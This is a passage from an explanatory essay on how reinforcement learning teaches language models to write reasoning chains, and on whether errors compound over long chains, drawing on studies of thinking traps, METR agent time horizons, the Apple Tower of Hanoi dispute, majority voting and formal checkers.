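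The networks had learned to write the running parities, but they did it only a quarter of the time. Out of 200 sampled responses, about 50 contained the full chain and the right answer. The other 150 were one-token guesses, half of them right. All the long responses begin with the first bit of the input, since that is the first running parity, and about 75 of the guesses happen to be the same bit. After writing that bit, a network is therefore more likely to stop (75 cases) than to continue (50 cases), so a network that always takes the more likely option stops there and gives the first bit as its answer.

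If we now train on only the correct answers, 50 of the 125 are long, so the share of long chains rises from 25% to 40%. Once that share passes one third, continuing becomes the more likely option, and the network then writes the whole chain and gets every answer right. Each round doubles the odds of a long chain, so nine rounds would be enough even if only one example in a thousand initially contained the steps.

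In the experiments, accuracy rose from about 50% to 100% after very little reinforcement learning, and the typical response grew from 1 token to 50. The network's architecture and size stayed the same, so this is cleaner evidence than the history of o1. But the proof covers only a simplified linear model and a reward that checks the whole chain.

Tsilivis and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained the small model Llama 3.2 3B on school mathematics problems, only about 5% of which came with worked steps. Reinforcement learning quickly brought it to the accuracy of a version that had seen steps for every problem. It then kept improving, and its responses were longer and looked different from the training examples.

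### Why the base model must sometimes succeed

If all 16 answers are wrong, they get the same reward and none is above the average, so training doesn't favor any answer over the others. The same happens when all 16 are right. *Ceiling of a Task* reports such a case, in which reinforcement learning left a model unchanged because the model already solved every problem.

A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem gets at least one right answer in about 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts, which is slow but workable. With a one-in-a-million chance, it would need more than 60,000 groups on average for one success. Small differences in reliability at each step have a large effect on these odds. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 30-step solution without a mistake about 4% of the time, while a model that gets each step right 50% of the time does so about once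 in a billion attempts. This may be why rewarding right answers became so much more useful as base models improved.

In one experiment, Tsilivis and colleagues trained networks to multiply seven-digit numbers, with worked steps in only 10% of the examples. None of the three runs learned to carry out the steps, even after 38 hours of computing on GPUs, and reinforcement learning then failed as well.

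Easier problems can provide the missing successes. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that is given two separate trails of points and has to find the end of the one it starts on. It gets a reward only for the right final point. At the start of training, it tends slightly to move forwards but sometimes jumps to the other trail.

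To simplify, suppose the model has a 10% chance of getting lost at each step, and once lost ends up on either trail with equal probability. Starting two steps from the end, it succeeds 90.5% of the time. If training lowers the chance of getting lost to 9%, success rises to 91.4%, a difference that is detectable in the reward. Starting 200 steps from the end, the model's advantage over guessing is less than one in 100 million in both cases, so the improvement is too small to detect.

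Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that with enough easy examples the network learns to follow the trail in a number of training steps that grows only polynomially with its length, and that it can then follow trails longer than those it trained on. If every example is hard, it stays practically unchanged for exponentially long. The theorems cover a one-layer network with simplified attention, but the researchers also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on systems of equations that take up to 15 steps to solve:

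| Problems used in training | Accuracy on 15-step problems |
|---|---|
| 15 steps only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 steps | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 steps | 91.6% |

A model trained without any 15-step problems did far better than one trained only on them. Training only on very simple problems also failed, so the mix of training problems matters.

Rewarding the final answer also doesn't fully determine how a model reaches it. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that a network that moves back and forth along the correct path for arbitrarily long can earn almost the same reward as one that goes straight to the end. Their trained networks nevertheless learned the direct route, and when they gave Qwen a simpler version of the equations task, 98 of 100 correct solutions used an efficient step-by-step method. Large reasoning models aren't always this efficient, and some write much more than a problem needs.

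The method therefore works best on problems that a model solves some of the time and whose answers are easy to check. Developers can extend it to harder problems by starting with easier ones and increasing the difficulty as the model improves. This is much harder to do in areas such as open-ended research, where a correct answer may take months to confirm and there may be no series of easier problems leading up to it.

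## Do errors compound as a chain of reasoning grows?

A longer chain of thought gives a model more chances to go wrong. Yann LeCun, who made the argument while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks this dooms models that write one token after another. If each step goes wrong with probability e, all n steps are right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Shvets and Bei, 2025) gives the usual example, in which a 1% error rate leaves about a 37% chance of getting 100 steps right. Over 1,000 steps, the chance falls to 0.004%.

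Training can lower the error rate e, but this only postpones the decline. Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the chance of success halves about every 0.69/e steps, which is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%. LeCun was still making the argument in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

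The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model can't repair them. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview recounted in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025).

Whether or not errors are independent, the chance that every step is right equals (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)(1 − e₃)..., where each e is the chance that a step goes wrong when all earlier ones were right. LeCun's formula follows if these error rates are all the same. If they fall quickly enough, even an endless chain has some chance of containing no errors. For example, if the rate is 1% at the first step, 1/4 of 1% at the second, 1/9 of 1% at the third and so on, more than 98% of chains never go wrong.

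The argument that errors compound depends mostly on what it assumes about repair. A Japanese page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* (roughly, "autoregressive LLMs always go wrong"), reproduces the thread in which LeCun defined e as the probability that a token "exits the tree of 'correct' answers". A model that corrects a mistake and reaches the right answer has never left that tree. So e is the probability of a fatal mistake, and fatal mistakes may be far rarer than visible ones. A model that gets half of its 20,000-token chains right has a fatal error rate of about 0.0035% per token. The algebra is correct, but we would have to measure e to draw conclusions about real models from it.

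Arbuzov and colleagues think most tokens carry almost no risk. They estimate that 5% to 10% are "key tokens", where a mistake would derail the text. If a 1,000-token answer has 50 key tokens with an error rate of 1%, and the other 950 have a rate of 0.001%, the whole answer will be right about 60% of the time. If every token had the 1% rate, it would be right about 0.004% of the time.

But the decline is still exponential if key tokens are a fixed share of the text. At 10,000 tokens and 500 key tokens, the same calculation gives 0.6%. Arbuzov and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. That may be true of an essay that keeps returning to the same few facts, but it's hard to see how it could be true of the shuffled cups, where every new order depends on the one before. Their paper also has no experiments. It takes the share of key tokens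 from work on which words depend on distant context, and those are not necessarily the same words that can ruin an answer.

### If a model can repair its mistakes

Miranda suggests comparing LeCun's formula with a chain that has two states, on track and off track. Suppose a model on track goes wrong with probability 1% at each step, and a model off track recovers with probability 10%. In the long run the model goes off track as often as it recovers, so it is on track 0.10/(0.01 + 0.10) ≈ 91% of the time. If it starts on track, its chance of being on track after n steps is about 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.89ⁿ.

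| Steps | Never went wrong | On track now, with 10% recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 94% |
| 100 | 37% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 91% |

After 1,000 steps, nearly every chain has gone wrong at some point, but nine in ten are on track. For a question with one final answer, only the share of chains on track at the end (last column) matters. For a formal proof, where one false line spoils everything, the share that have ever gone wrong (middle column) also matters, unless the model can go back and delete the false line.

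The 91% depends heavily on the recovery rate. If the recovery rate is 1% per step instead of 10%, the model is on track half the time, and at 0.1% it is on track 9% of the time. The calculation also assumes that recovery is as likely after 500 steps off track as after one. Miranda proposes this test but reports no results, so the numbers have to come from elsewhere.

### Error rates step by step

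*Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) provided the best-known early evidence that errors compound. GPT-4 got only 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right, and its accuracy fell quickly as the numbers grew. Dziri and colleagues concluded that transformers often match pieces of calculations they have seen instead of carrying out the method. That failure is different from making mistakes while carrying out a known method, and it is easier to fix. As the previous section described, even a network without attention can learn four-digit multiplication from fully worked examples.

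*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tests newer models on a task where the method is simple and only accuracy counts. The model sees a list of 8 to 16 items and has to reach a target order by swapping neighbours, writing out the list after every swap. The table compares the results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with two calculations. The first assumes a constant error rate of 3.1% per swap, the rate Guo and colleagues measured for steps that follow a correct step. The second uses the rate they fitted to these results, which starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with every step. Both calculations use the middle of each range in the table, taking the last range as 51 to 60.

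| Swaps needed | GPT-4o | Constant 3.1% | Rising rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 87.5% | 84% | 88% |
| 11–20 | 64.5% | 61% | 65% |
| 21–30 | 43.0% | 45% | 43% |
| 31–40 | 25.8% | 33% | 26% |
| 41–50 | 13.9% | 24% | 14% |
| More than 50 | 6.6% | 17% | 7% |

The rising error rate fits well because Guo and colleagues chose it to fit, but a statistical test on 5,000 separate problems also rejected a constant rate. So on this task a long chain does worse than LeCun's formula predicts. They think this happens because attention spreads over more and more of the model's own text. Their evidence is a correlation, and they acknowledge that spread and accuracy both change with depth anyway.

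Errors also come in clusters. A step was wrong 3.1% of the time after a correct step and 8.9% of the time after a wrong one, so errors are not independent. The 8.9% almost certainly counts new mistakes made on top of a list that was already wrong, so it does not imply that the model recovered from 91% of its errors. With that recovery rate, about 97% of chains would be correct at any length, but GPT-4o solved only 7% of the longest problems.

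One of their examples shows why such a mistake lasts. The model has to swap the second and third items of the list 1, 3, 4, 2, 5, which gives 1, 4, 3, 2, 5, but it writes 1, 4, 2, 3, 5. The next swap starts from this wrong list and nothing in the task prompts the model to look back, so it can carry out every later swap correctly and still finish with the wrong order.

All twelve models, including reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1, fell below 50% between 19 and 31 swaps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 dropped below that level at 27. Yet by METR's first estimate, it completes about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours, and such tasks surely involve more than 27 steps. An agent writing software can run its code and see that something has broken. Guo and colleagues limit their claim to exact tracking, and 27 steps is a poor guide to how long a chain can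 be in general.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues had also tested execution separately from planning, by giving models the plan and all the facts they needed so that only simple steps remained. Per-step accuracy still declined as the task went on. Part of the decline came from what they call self-conditioning, in which a model makes more mistakes when its context contains its earlier mistakes. Larger models could do longer tasks but were no less prone to this. Letting a model think before each answer reduced self-conditioning, so errors may compound less in reasoning models than in the older models that made the argument popular.

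They also point out that gains in per-step accuracy compound, just as errors do. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the tasks that a model can finish ten times longer, even though the gain looks trivial on a test of single steps.

### Thinking traps

Reasoning models often write something like "wait, let me check that", which looks like the recovery in the two-state chain. Researchers disagree about how much this reflection helps. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies on both sides. Some find that reflection prevents reasoning from collapsing, and others find that it is mostly superficial. One of the studies found that reflection rarely changes the final answer, but that training on chains that contain it makes a model's first attempt more accurate.

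Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, studied what happens after a serious mistake, using chains from four open models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, on difficult mathematics problems. A thinking trap is an early wrong commitment, such as a false assumption, that the rest of the chain builds on without revising. Of 484 failed chains, 89% contained one, with a share of 93% for the smallest model and 80% for the largest. An AI judge with access to the right answers located the traps. Two people checked 100 of its judgements and agreed with 93%.

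Chen and colleagues counted traps only in chains that ended in a wrong answer. A chain in which the model made the same mistake and then fixed it would usually end in a right answer, so the 89% isn't the share of mistakes that models fail to recover from.

Their experiment with restarts is more informative. They cut failed chains at different places and had the model continue from there many times:

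| Model | Right after restarting just before the trap | Right after restarting at a later self-check | Right after restarting at a random place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 13.9% | 9.5% | 4.7% |
| 8 billion | 16.5% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| 20 billion | 17.5% | 6.7% | 4.3% |

These problems were hard for the models even with a clean start, and leaving the trap in the text cut their chance of success by between a third and three fifths. Under LeCun's second assumption, the trap would have cut it to zero, so the assumption is false for these models, though it isn't far off for the 20-billion-parameter one. Restarting at a self-check also worked better than restarting at a random place, so self-checks do seem to help.

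These recovery rates are also much lower than in the two-state example, where the model recovered 10% of the time at every step. Here it recovered about 7% to 10% of the time over the whole rest of the chain. The model builds more text on a trap as the chain goes on, so the chance of recovery probably falls. If so, the share of chains on track would keep declining instead of leveling off at 91% as in the two-state example.

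Chen and colleagues also trained a small model to predict where a trap begins and restart the chain just before it. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average on five benchmarks from 64.5% to 69.1%, but lowered the largest model's from 80.6% to 79.2%. Stronger models benefit less from these restarts, and cutting a chain in the wrong place can discard correct reasoning.

### Errors that settle, add up or multiply

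So far a step has been either right or wrong. In many calculations it can be slightly off, and what matters then is what later steps do to the deviation. Suppose each step adds an error of 1 and multiplies the earlier error by some factor:

| Factor | Error after 10 steps | Error after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 16 | 138,000 |

With a factor of 0.9, each step corrects a little of the earlier error, and the total error settles at 10. With a factor of 1 the error accumulates, and with 1.1 each step amplifies it. The three cases are hard to tell apart after only ten steps, so a model that seems fine on short problems could be in any of them.

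In *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, Takanami and Pehlevan (2026) find all three in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. The task is linear regression, finding the weights that best fit a set of examples. The chain of thought is gradient descent, a standard method that improves an estimate of the weights in small steps. They train a small attention network to predict each next estimate from the current one, then run it for more steps than it saw in training.

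Each correct step pushes the estimate towards the data and subtracts what the current estimate already explains. An undertrained network learns the subtraction only for some directions. In the others it keeps adding the same push after it should have stopped, so its error grows in proportion to the number of steps. In another regime the error grows exponentially.

With enough worked transitions in its training data, the network recovers the exact method and can run far longer than its training chains. For a problem with 96 unknown weights and at least as many examples in the prompt, it needs slightly more than 96 transitions, not counting the first in each chain. With only 60 examples in the prompt, it needs more than 153. When prompts are short, adding training chains can make long runs worse at first, then better as more are added. Takanami and Pehlevan found similar behaviour in somewhat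 more realistic attention networks, though these are still very different from a language model.

A less cautious paper, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Reasoning Space*, treats a language model's whole chain as a process in the third row of the table. Random noise enters at each step and the network amplifies it, until the total passes a threshold and the reasoning collapses. If errors grow by a factor ρ per step, noise has variance σ² and the threshold is Ψ, the longest useful chain is about

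N* = ln(1 + Ψ(ρ² − 1)/σ²) / (2 ln ρ).

If errors grow by 10.5% per step, so that ln ρ = 0.1, and the threshold is 100 times the noise, then N* is about 16 steps. Halving the noise raises it to only 19, whereas under LeCun's formula, halving the error rate doubles the length of chain a model can manage. The two accounts therefore predict different gains from better models, and the evidence favours LeCun's. Sinha and colleagues found that small improvements per step bring large gains in length, and AI agents now manage far longer tasks than they did a few years ago. Both findings would be very surprising if every small error grew exponentially.

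The formula depends on ρ being greater than 1. The paper assumes this is typical of complex generation but doesn't measure it. If ρ is below 1, the noise settles and there is no limit. The paper's experiments do show accuracy rising and then falling as models search more widely or more deeply for an answer, but they only test models up to o1-mini, from 2024.

### Overthinking and the Apple dispute

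Longer reasoning sometimes makes answers worse, which researchers call overthinking. *Limited Reasoning Space* gives an example in which David has five apples, eats two and buys a box that can hold ten. A short chain gives the correct answer of three apples, but if the model keeps going, it starts to treat the box as relevant.

It is hard to tell from ordinary use how common this is, because models write more on hard problems and also fail more often on them, however much they write. A better test is to change the length while keeping the problem the same. When Guo and colleagues told models to take as many steps as they needed and not to rush, accuracy on the swapping task rose by about one percentage point.

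The most public argument about long chains began in June 2025, when Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size: the Tower of Hanoi, checker jumping, a river crossing and rearranging stacked blocks. On small puzzles, the models often found the answer early and then went on to explore wrong ones. On medium puzzles, they beat versions of the same models that didn't reason at length. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero. Giving the models the solution method in the prompt didn't help on the Tower of Hanoi. The paper also found, as Hu and colleagues note, that chains grew longer with difficulty up to a point and then became shorter, although the models had room to write more.

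A small, constant error rate would produce a sudden collapse on this puzzle, so the collapse doesn't prove, as many people thought, that such models don't really reason. The Tower of Hanoi with N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. Suppose a model solves seven disks (127 moves) 90% of the time, which means an error rate of about 0.08% per move. At the same rate, it solves eight disks 81% of the time, nine 65%, ten 43%, eleven 18% and twelve 3%. On a graph of accuracy against the number of disks, this looks like a sudden drop, even though the error rate per move is constant.

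Alex Lawsen, then at Open Philanthropy, published a reply under the title *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with the AI model Claude Opus as a co-author. He later explained that it had started as a joke and contained mistakes, but two of its points matter:

- The largest towers couldn't fit. At about ten tokens a move, 13 disks need some 82,000 tokens, and the Apple team allowed up to 64,000.
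- Some of the river crossings were impossible. With a boat for three and six or more pairs of travellers, the puzzle has no solution, yet the Apple team had counted these cases as failures.

A lack of space doesn't explain why models already failed the Tower of Hanoi at around ten disks, where the answer takes only about 10,000 tokens. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tests. Models still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they could work through the solution a few moves at a time. They easily solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed.

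The river-crossing result came from an error in the test, but the Tower of Hanoi result was partly real. It measured whether models could write out hundreds or thousands of moves without a mistake. Few people could do that reliably either, and anyone who needed the list would write a short program to produce it. The models in the study date from early 2025 or before, so the number of disks at which they failed is out of date. Any model that has a fixed chance of error on each move and never checks its work will still fail beyond some number of disks, because each added disk doubles the number of moves and the chance of getting them all right soon falls close to zero.

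### A half-life for AI agents

Unlike puzzles, most work doesn't have a known number of steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord applied the idea of compounding errors to METR's measurements of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a computer. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where a task's length is the time a skilled human would take to do it.

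Success then declines exponentially with task length. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks, since it has to get through two hours in a row, and about 6% of four-hour tasks. The 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life, and the horizon for any other success rate p is ln p / ln 0.5 times as long. That factor is 0.32 for 80%, about one seventh for 90% and about one seventieth for 99%.

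If the failure rate is constant, whatever its size, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, apart from measurement error. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was 15 minutes. That ratio, 0.25, is close enough to 0.32 given how noisy the data are. METR's first figures for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, a ratio of only 0.09. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in the same month, they were 2 hours 42 minutes and 32 minutes, a ratio of 0.20.

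METR's method limits how much we can conclude from this. It fits one S-shaped curve to an agent's results and reads both the 50% and 80% horizons off it, so the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon depends only on the curve's steepness. A few surprising successes on long tasks flatten the curve and move the two horizons apart, and METR had few tasks that long. Its 95% interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. If we keep the 80% horizon at 27 minutes, the ratio could be anything from 0.02 to 0.25.

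The pattern across many models is more reliable than the ratio for one. By February 2026 Ord had changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he reports that Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate rise or fall during a task. The success rate on this curve is exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ), where t is the length of the task and λ sets the overall scale. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is less than 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, with little change over the years. For people, he estimated about 0.37.

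With k = 0.6, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes 35% of two-hour tasks and 63% of half-hour tasks. Under the half-life model, it would complete 25% and 71%. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon should be about 0.15 for agents and 0.05 for people. Opus 4.5's ratio is 0.09, so Ord expected its k to be closer to the human value. Hamilton's estimate of it was similar to the k of other agents, which puzzled Ord.

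People did better on long tasks than the half-life model predicts. In METR's data, they completed about half of tasks that take an hour and a half and more than 20% of tasks that take 12 hours. Ord gave the model's prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but it should be about 0.4% by his own rule that doubling a task's length squares the success rate. He suggested that people may be better at fixing earlier mistakes.

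A falling failure rate doesn't prove that agents repair their mistakes, however. Suppose every task has a constant failure rate, but agents get through each hour of easy tasks 90% of the time and each hour of hard ones only 10% of the time. If half the tasks are of each kind, the average success rate is 50% at one hour and 41% at two, because nearly all the two-hour successes are on easy tasks. The ratio of the two horizons is 0.21, even though the failure rate never changes within any task. Ord raised this possibility himself. Mistakes concentrated early in a task could also make the failure rate fall without any repair. In Chen and colleagues' chains, 44% of traps began in the first fifth, and an agent that has chosen a sound approach may already be past the riskiest part.

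The choice of curve matters most at the high success rates that many jobs require. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, with METR's fitting slightly better, but Ord notes that their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20. For an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours, Hamilton's curve with k = 0.6 would give a 99% horizon of about 12 seconds, and METR's would give about four minutes.

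## Can voting, checking and tools keep long chains correct?

The chance that a long chain fails depends on both the model and the system around it. Software can run each step several times and compare the answers, or pass each answer to a program that tests it. Engineers have long used both methods to get reliable results from unreliable parts.

John von Neumann worked out the basic theory of computing reliably with unreliable components in his 1952 lectures, published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. He considered circuits in which every gate sometimes gives the wrong output. His solution, as outlined in *Reliable computation from contextual correlations* (2017), is to run several copies of the computation side by side and use majority gates to compare them along the way, which brings the error rate back down. The majority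 gates are noisy too, so they can't remove every error.

Suppose each of a majority gate's three inputs is wrong with probability x, and the gate itself flips its output with probability ε. The output is then wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3x² − 2x³).

If ε is 1% and the copies start with an error rate of 10%, successive rounds of majority gates lower it to 3.7%, 1.4% and 1.1%. If ε is 20%, the error rate instead rises from 10% to 22% to 27% and approaches 50%, where the copies hold no information. The threshold between these outcomes is an ε of one sixth, which *Maximum Error Modeling for Fault-Tolerant Computation using Maximum a posteriori (MAP) Hypothesis* (2009) attributes to von Neumann.

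Below that limit, the redundancy needed for reliability grows slowly with circuit size. According to *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023), keeping an N-gate circuit's probability of failure to at most δ multiplies the number of gates by a factor that grows as log(N/δ). With δ at 1%, going from 1,000 gates to a million raises that factor by roughly 60%, because N/δ goes from 10⁵ to 10⁸. The factor can still be large. The 2009 paper cites a comparison in which devices that fail 1% of the time needed thousandfold redundancy.

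### Voting on every step

The same idea works for a chain of reasoning if several copies of a model answer each step and the majority answer goes on to the next step. The table covers the case where each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and all the wrong answers agree, which is the worst case for voting.

| Votes per step | Wrong steps per million | All of 1,000 steps right | All of 1,000,000 steps right |
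|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.004% | 0% |
| 3 | 298 | 74% | 0% |
| 5 | 10 | 99% | 0.005% |
| 7 | 0.3 | 99.97% | 71% |
| 9 | 0.01 | more than 99.99% | 99% |

Every two extra votes cut the error rate by a factor of about 30, so they allow a chain about 30 times longer. The number of votes needed per step therefore grows only as the logarithm of the chain's length, so a chain a thousand times longer needs nine votes per step instead of five. The copies can answer at the same time, so voting multiplies the compute but adds little delay.

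Voting only at the end would take far more steps. A chain of 1,000 steps is entirely correct about once in 23,000 attempts, so getting even one correct chain takes about 23 million steps on average, compared with 5,000 for voting on every step with five copies.

All this depends on errors being independent. Von Neumann's gates fail separately, but copies of a language model share the same weights and read the same prompt, so whatever misleads one copy will probably mislead others. Suppose 999 of the 1,000 steps have an error rate of 0.94% and the remaining step has an error rate of 60%. The average error rate is still 1%, but with five votes per step, the whole chain is right only 31% of the time instead of 99%. More votes make this worse, because most copies get the hard step wrong and a larger vote is more likely to have a wrong majority.

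### A million moves without a mistake

The best-known test of step-by-step voting used the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle at the centre of the Apple dispute. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved it with 20 disks, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model handled a single move:

1. The software sends the model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of all 20 disks.
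2. The model replies with the next move and the position that results from it.
3. The software throws away any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format.
4. It collects replies until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, and passes the winning position on to the next call.

Every call starts with a short, fresh prompt, so the model never reads a long record of its own earlier work. This removes one way that errors build up over a chain.

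The rule in step 4 stops early when the replies agree and spends more votes on steps where they don't. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins a race to be k votes ahead with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, requiring a lead of two votes would get all the moves right about 35% of the time, and requiring a lead of three would raise that to 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues aimed for a 95% chance of success and calculated from their measurements that they needed a lead of three (k = 3).

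The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. It used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025 that doesn't write long chains of thought. In tests on single moves, small models like this one made about as few mistakes as more advanced reasoning models, and their error rate was stable as the number of disks increased. OpenAI's o3-mini made the fewest mistakes, but its higher price outweighed the savings from needing fewer votes.

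With a required lead of three votes, the run needed a little over three million valid replies. Meyerson and colleagues estimate that choosing gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models. They projected an even lower cost for gpt-oss-20B, an open model, but found its provider less reliable. They list its price as 20 cents per million output tokens, so three million replies of 500 tokens would cost about $300, not counting input.

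Their formula also covers calls that handle several moves. Handling m moves per call multiplies the cost by 1/p^(m−1), because two long replies are less likely to match exactly. At a 1% error rate, ten moves per call would cost about 9% more than one move per call, 100 moves would cost 2.7 times as much, and 1,000 moves about 23,000 times as much. But the formula assumes that the error rate doesn't rise within a reply, and evidence from the previous section suggests that it often does.

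Votes on the same step sometimes shared errors. If every step had been equally risky, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two steps in the whole run. The actual number was much higher until the researchers discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted, because these problems often signaled confusion. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time.

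Even with these filters, step 10,241 took 18 votes. The middle peg held only disk 13, and the right-hand peg held a stack with disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 at the top. Some replies had the list of disks backwards, with disk 14 on top, and moved disk 13 on to it. Because they wrote disk 13 in two different places in the list, their votes were split between two wrong answers. The right answer won, but a slightly more popular mistake could have ended the run. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes, or using different models, to make errors less alike.

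The puzzle also supplied several things that most work doesn't:

- The prompt contained a complete strategy. If the last move didn't involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise, and otherwise make the only legal move that leaves it alone.
- Someone had already divided the task into steps, each small enough for the model to get right nearly every time.
- The position of 20 disks fits in a line of text, so each call could get everything it needed.
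- Two replies either match exactly or don't, so counting votes is trivial.
- The researchers knew the right answer for every step, so they could measure the error rate on a sample and choose k before paying for the full run.

Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary from the company that employs most of the researchers, describes the result as "flawless execution of a known plan" and leaves planning to future work. The paper itself includes a small experiment in which the model also does the planning. Some copies of the model propose ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, others vote on the proposals, and others solve the pieces. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini got every product of two five-digit numbers right and about 95% of products of two six-digit numbers. This goes further than the Hanoi result, but multiplication also has well-known methods that the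 model has surely seen.

### Checks that need only one right answer

Voting compares a model's answers with each other, so it fails when the right answer is rare. A checker tests each answer against something else, such as the rules of logic, so one right answer is enough. Suppose a model gets each step right 10% of the time. Voting would usually fail if the wrong answers agree, but with a perfect checker the model can retry each step until it succeeds, which takes ten attempts on average. Allowing up to 110 attempts per step gives a 99% chance of completing 1,000 steps.

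A proof assistant, such as Lean, is the closest thing to a perfect checker, since it accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. But it can't check whether a valid step helps complete the proof, so the model may have to search through many dead ends. It also can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

Miranda proposed testing whether LeCun's exponential curve or the two-state chain with recovery better fits systems that combine a model with a checker such as Lean. If the chain fits better, he argues, the useful comparison is between models with and without a checker, whereas LeCun compares autoregressive models with a different kind of model.

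I expect the reliability of long chains to depend on the mistakes that the checker misses. Suppose a model gets 1% of steps wrong, a checker catches 99% of those mistakes and the model retries those steps, but nothing ever catches the rest. The error rate falls to about 0.01%, so a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds about 90% of the time instead of almost never. But the chance of success still falls exponentially with length, and a chain of 100,000 steps almost always fails. The decline stops being exponential only if later checks can expose earlier mistakes, or if the checker misses nothing.

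Proof assistants can't check ordinary reasoning in words, so developers often ask another language model to check it. An early mistake can mislead this judge too. If a chain wrongly says that 12 boxes of 8 hold 86 items and then that half of them is 43, the second step follows from the first, and a judge reading the whole chain may accept it. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues) introduces ARES, which judges each step using only premises that have already passed the check. Since 86 didn't pass, it can't support 43. The paper reports that ARES reliably finds such inherited errors where other methods fail, with probabilistic guarantees. A judgement about a sentence is still less certain than a proof assistant's verdict.

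One way running code helps is by taking steps out of the chain. A program of a few lines can track five cups through a million shuffles, and the model only has to write those lines correctly. This works whenever the steps follow a rule that the model can state in advance.

The other is that a program's output shows whether the code works. On MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs, at least one attempt got a perfect score on 17 of the 25 programs, and the best attempt scored over 99% on four more (Import AI newsletter, 2026). Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both rebuilt, in several programming languages, a 16,000-line program for handling evolutionary trees, at a cost of $100 to $400.

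Checking is unusually easy in these tasks because the existing program determines what counts as correct. Succeeding in at least one attempt is also a lower standard than succeeding every time, and it is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt is correct.

### When nothing flags the mistake

Results are much worse on long tasks in which a wrong intermediate result looks like a right one. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 68 data-analysis tasks built from public notebooks on Kaggle, a data-science competition website. Each task is a conversation of about 33 requests, and a request depends on results from an average of 11 turns earlier. In one task, about film markets in different countries, the agent must return at turn 24 to its scores from turn 12, before a penalty changed them.

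Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 48% of answers right on average, and the other four models scored between 32% and 44%. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenth of a task. The requests continue even after a wrong answer, so one mistake can make many later answers wrong.

Xu and colleagues then had an AI agent sort the wrong answers by cause, and people audited its labels. Between 52% of errors (for GPT-5.4) and 69% (for Kimi K2.6, an open model) came from the length of the task:

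| Type of error | What happens |
|---|---|
| Cascade | The agent does the current request correctly but starts from a wrong earlier result |
| State management | The agent uses, updates or restores the wrong version of the analysis |
| Context memory | The agent fails to recall or use earlier information |

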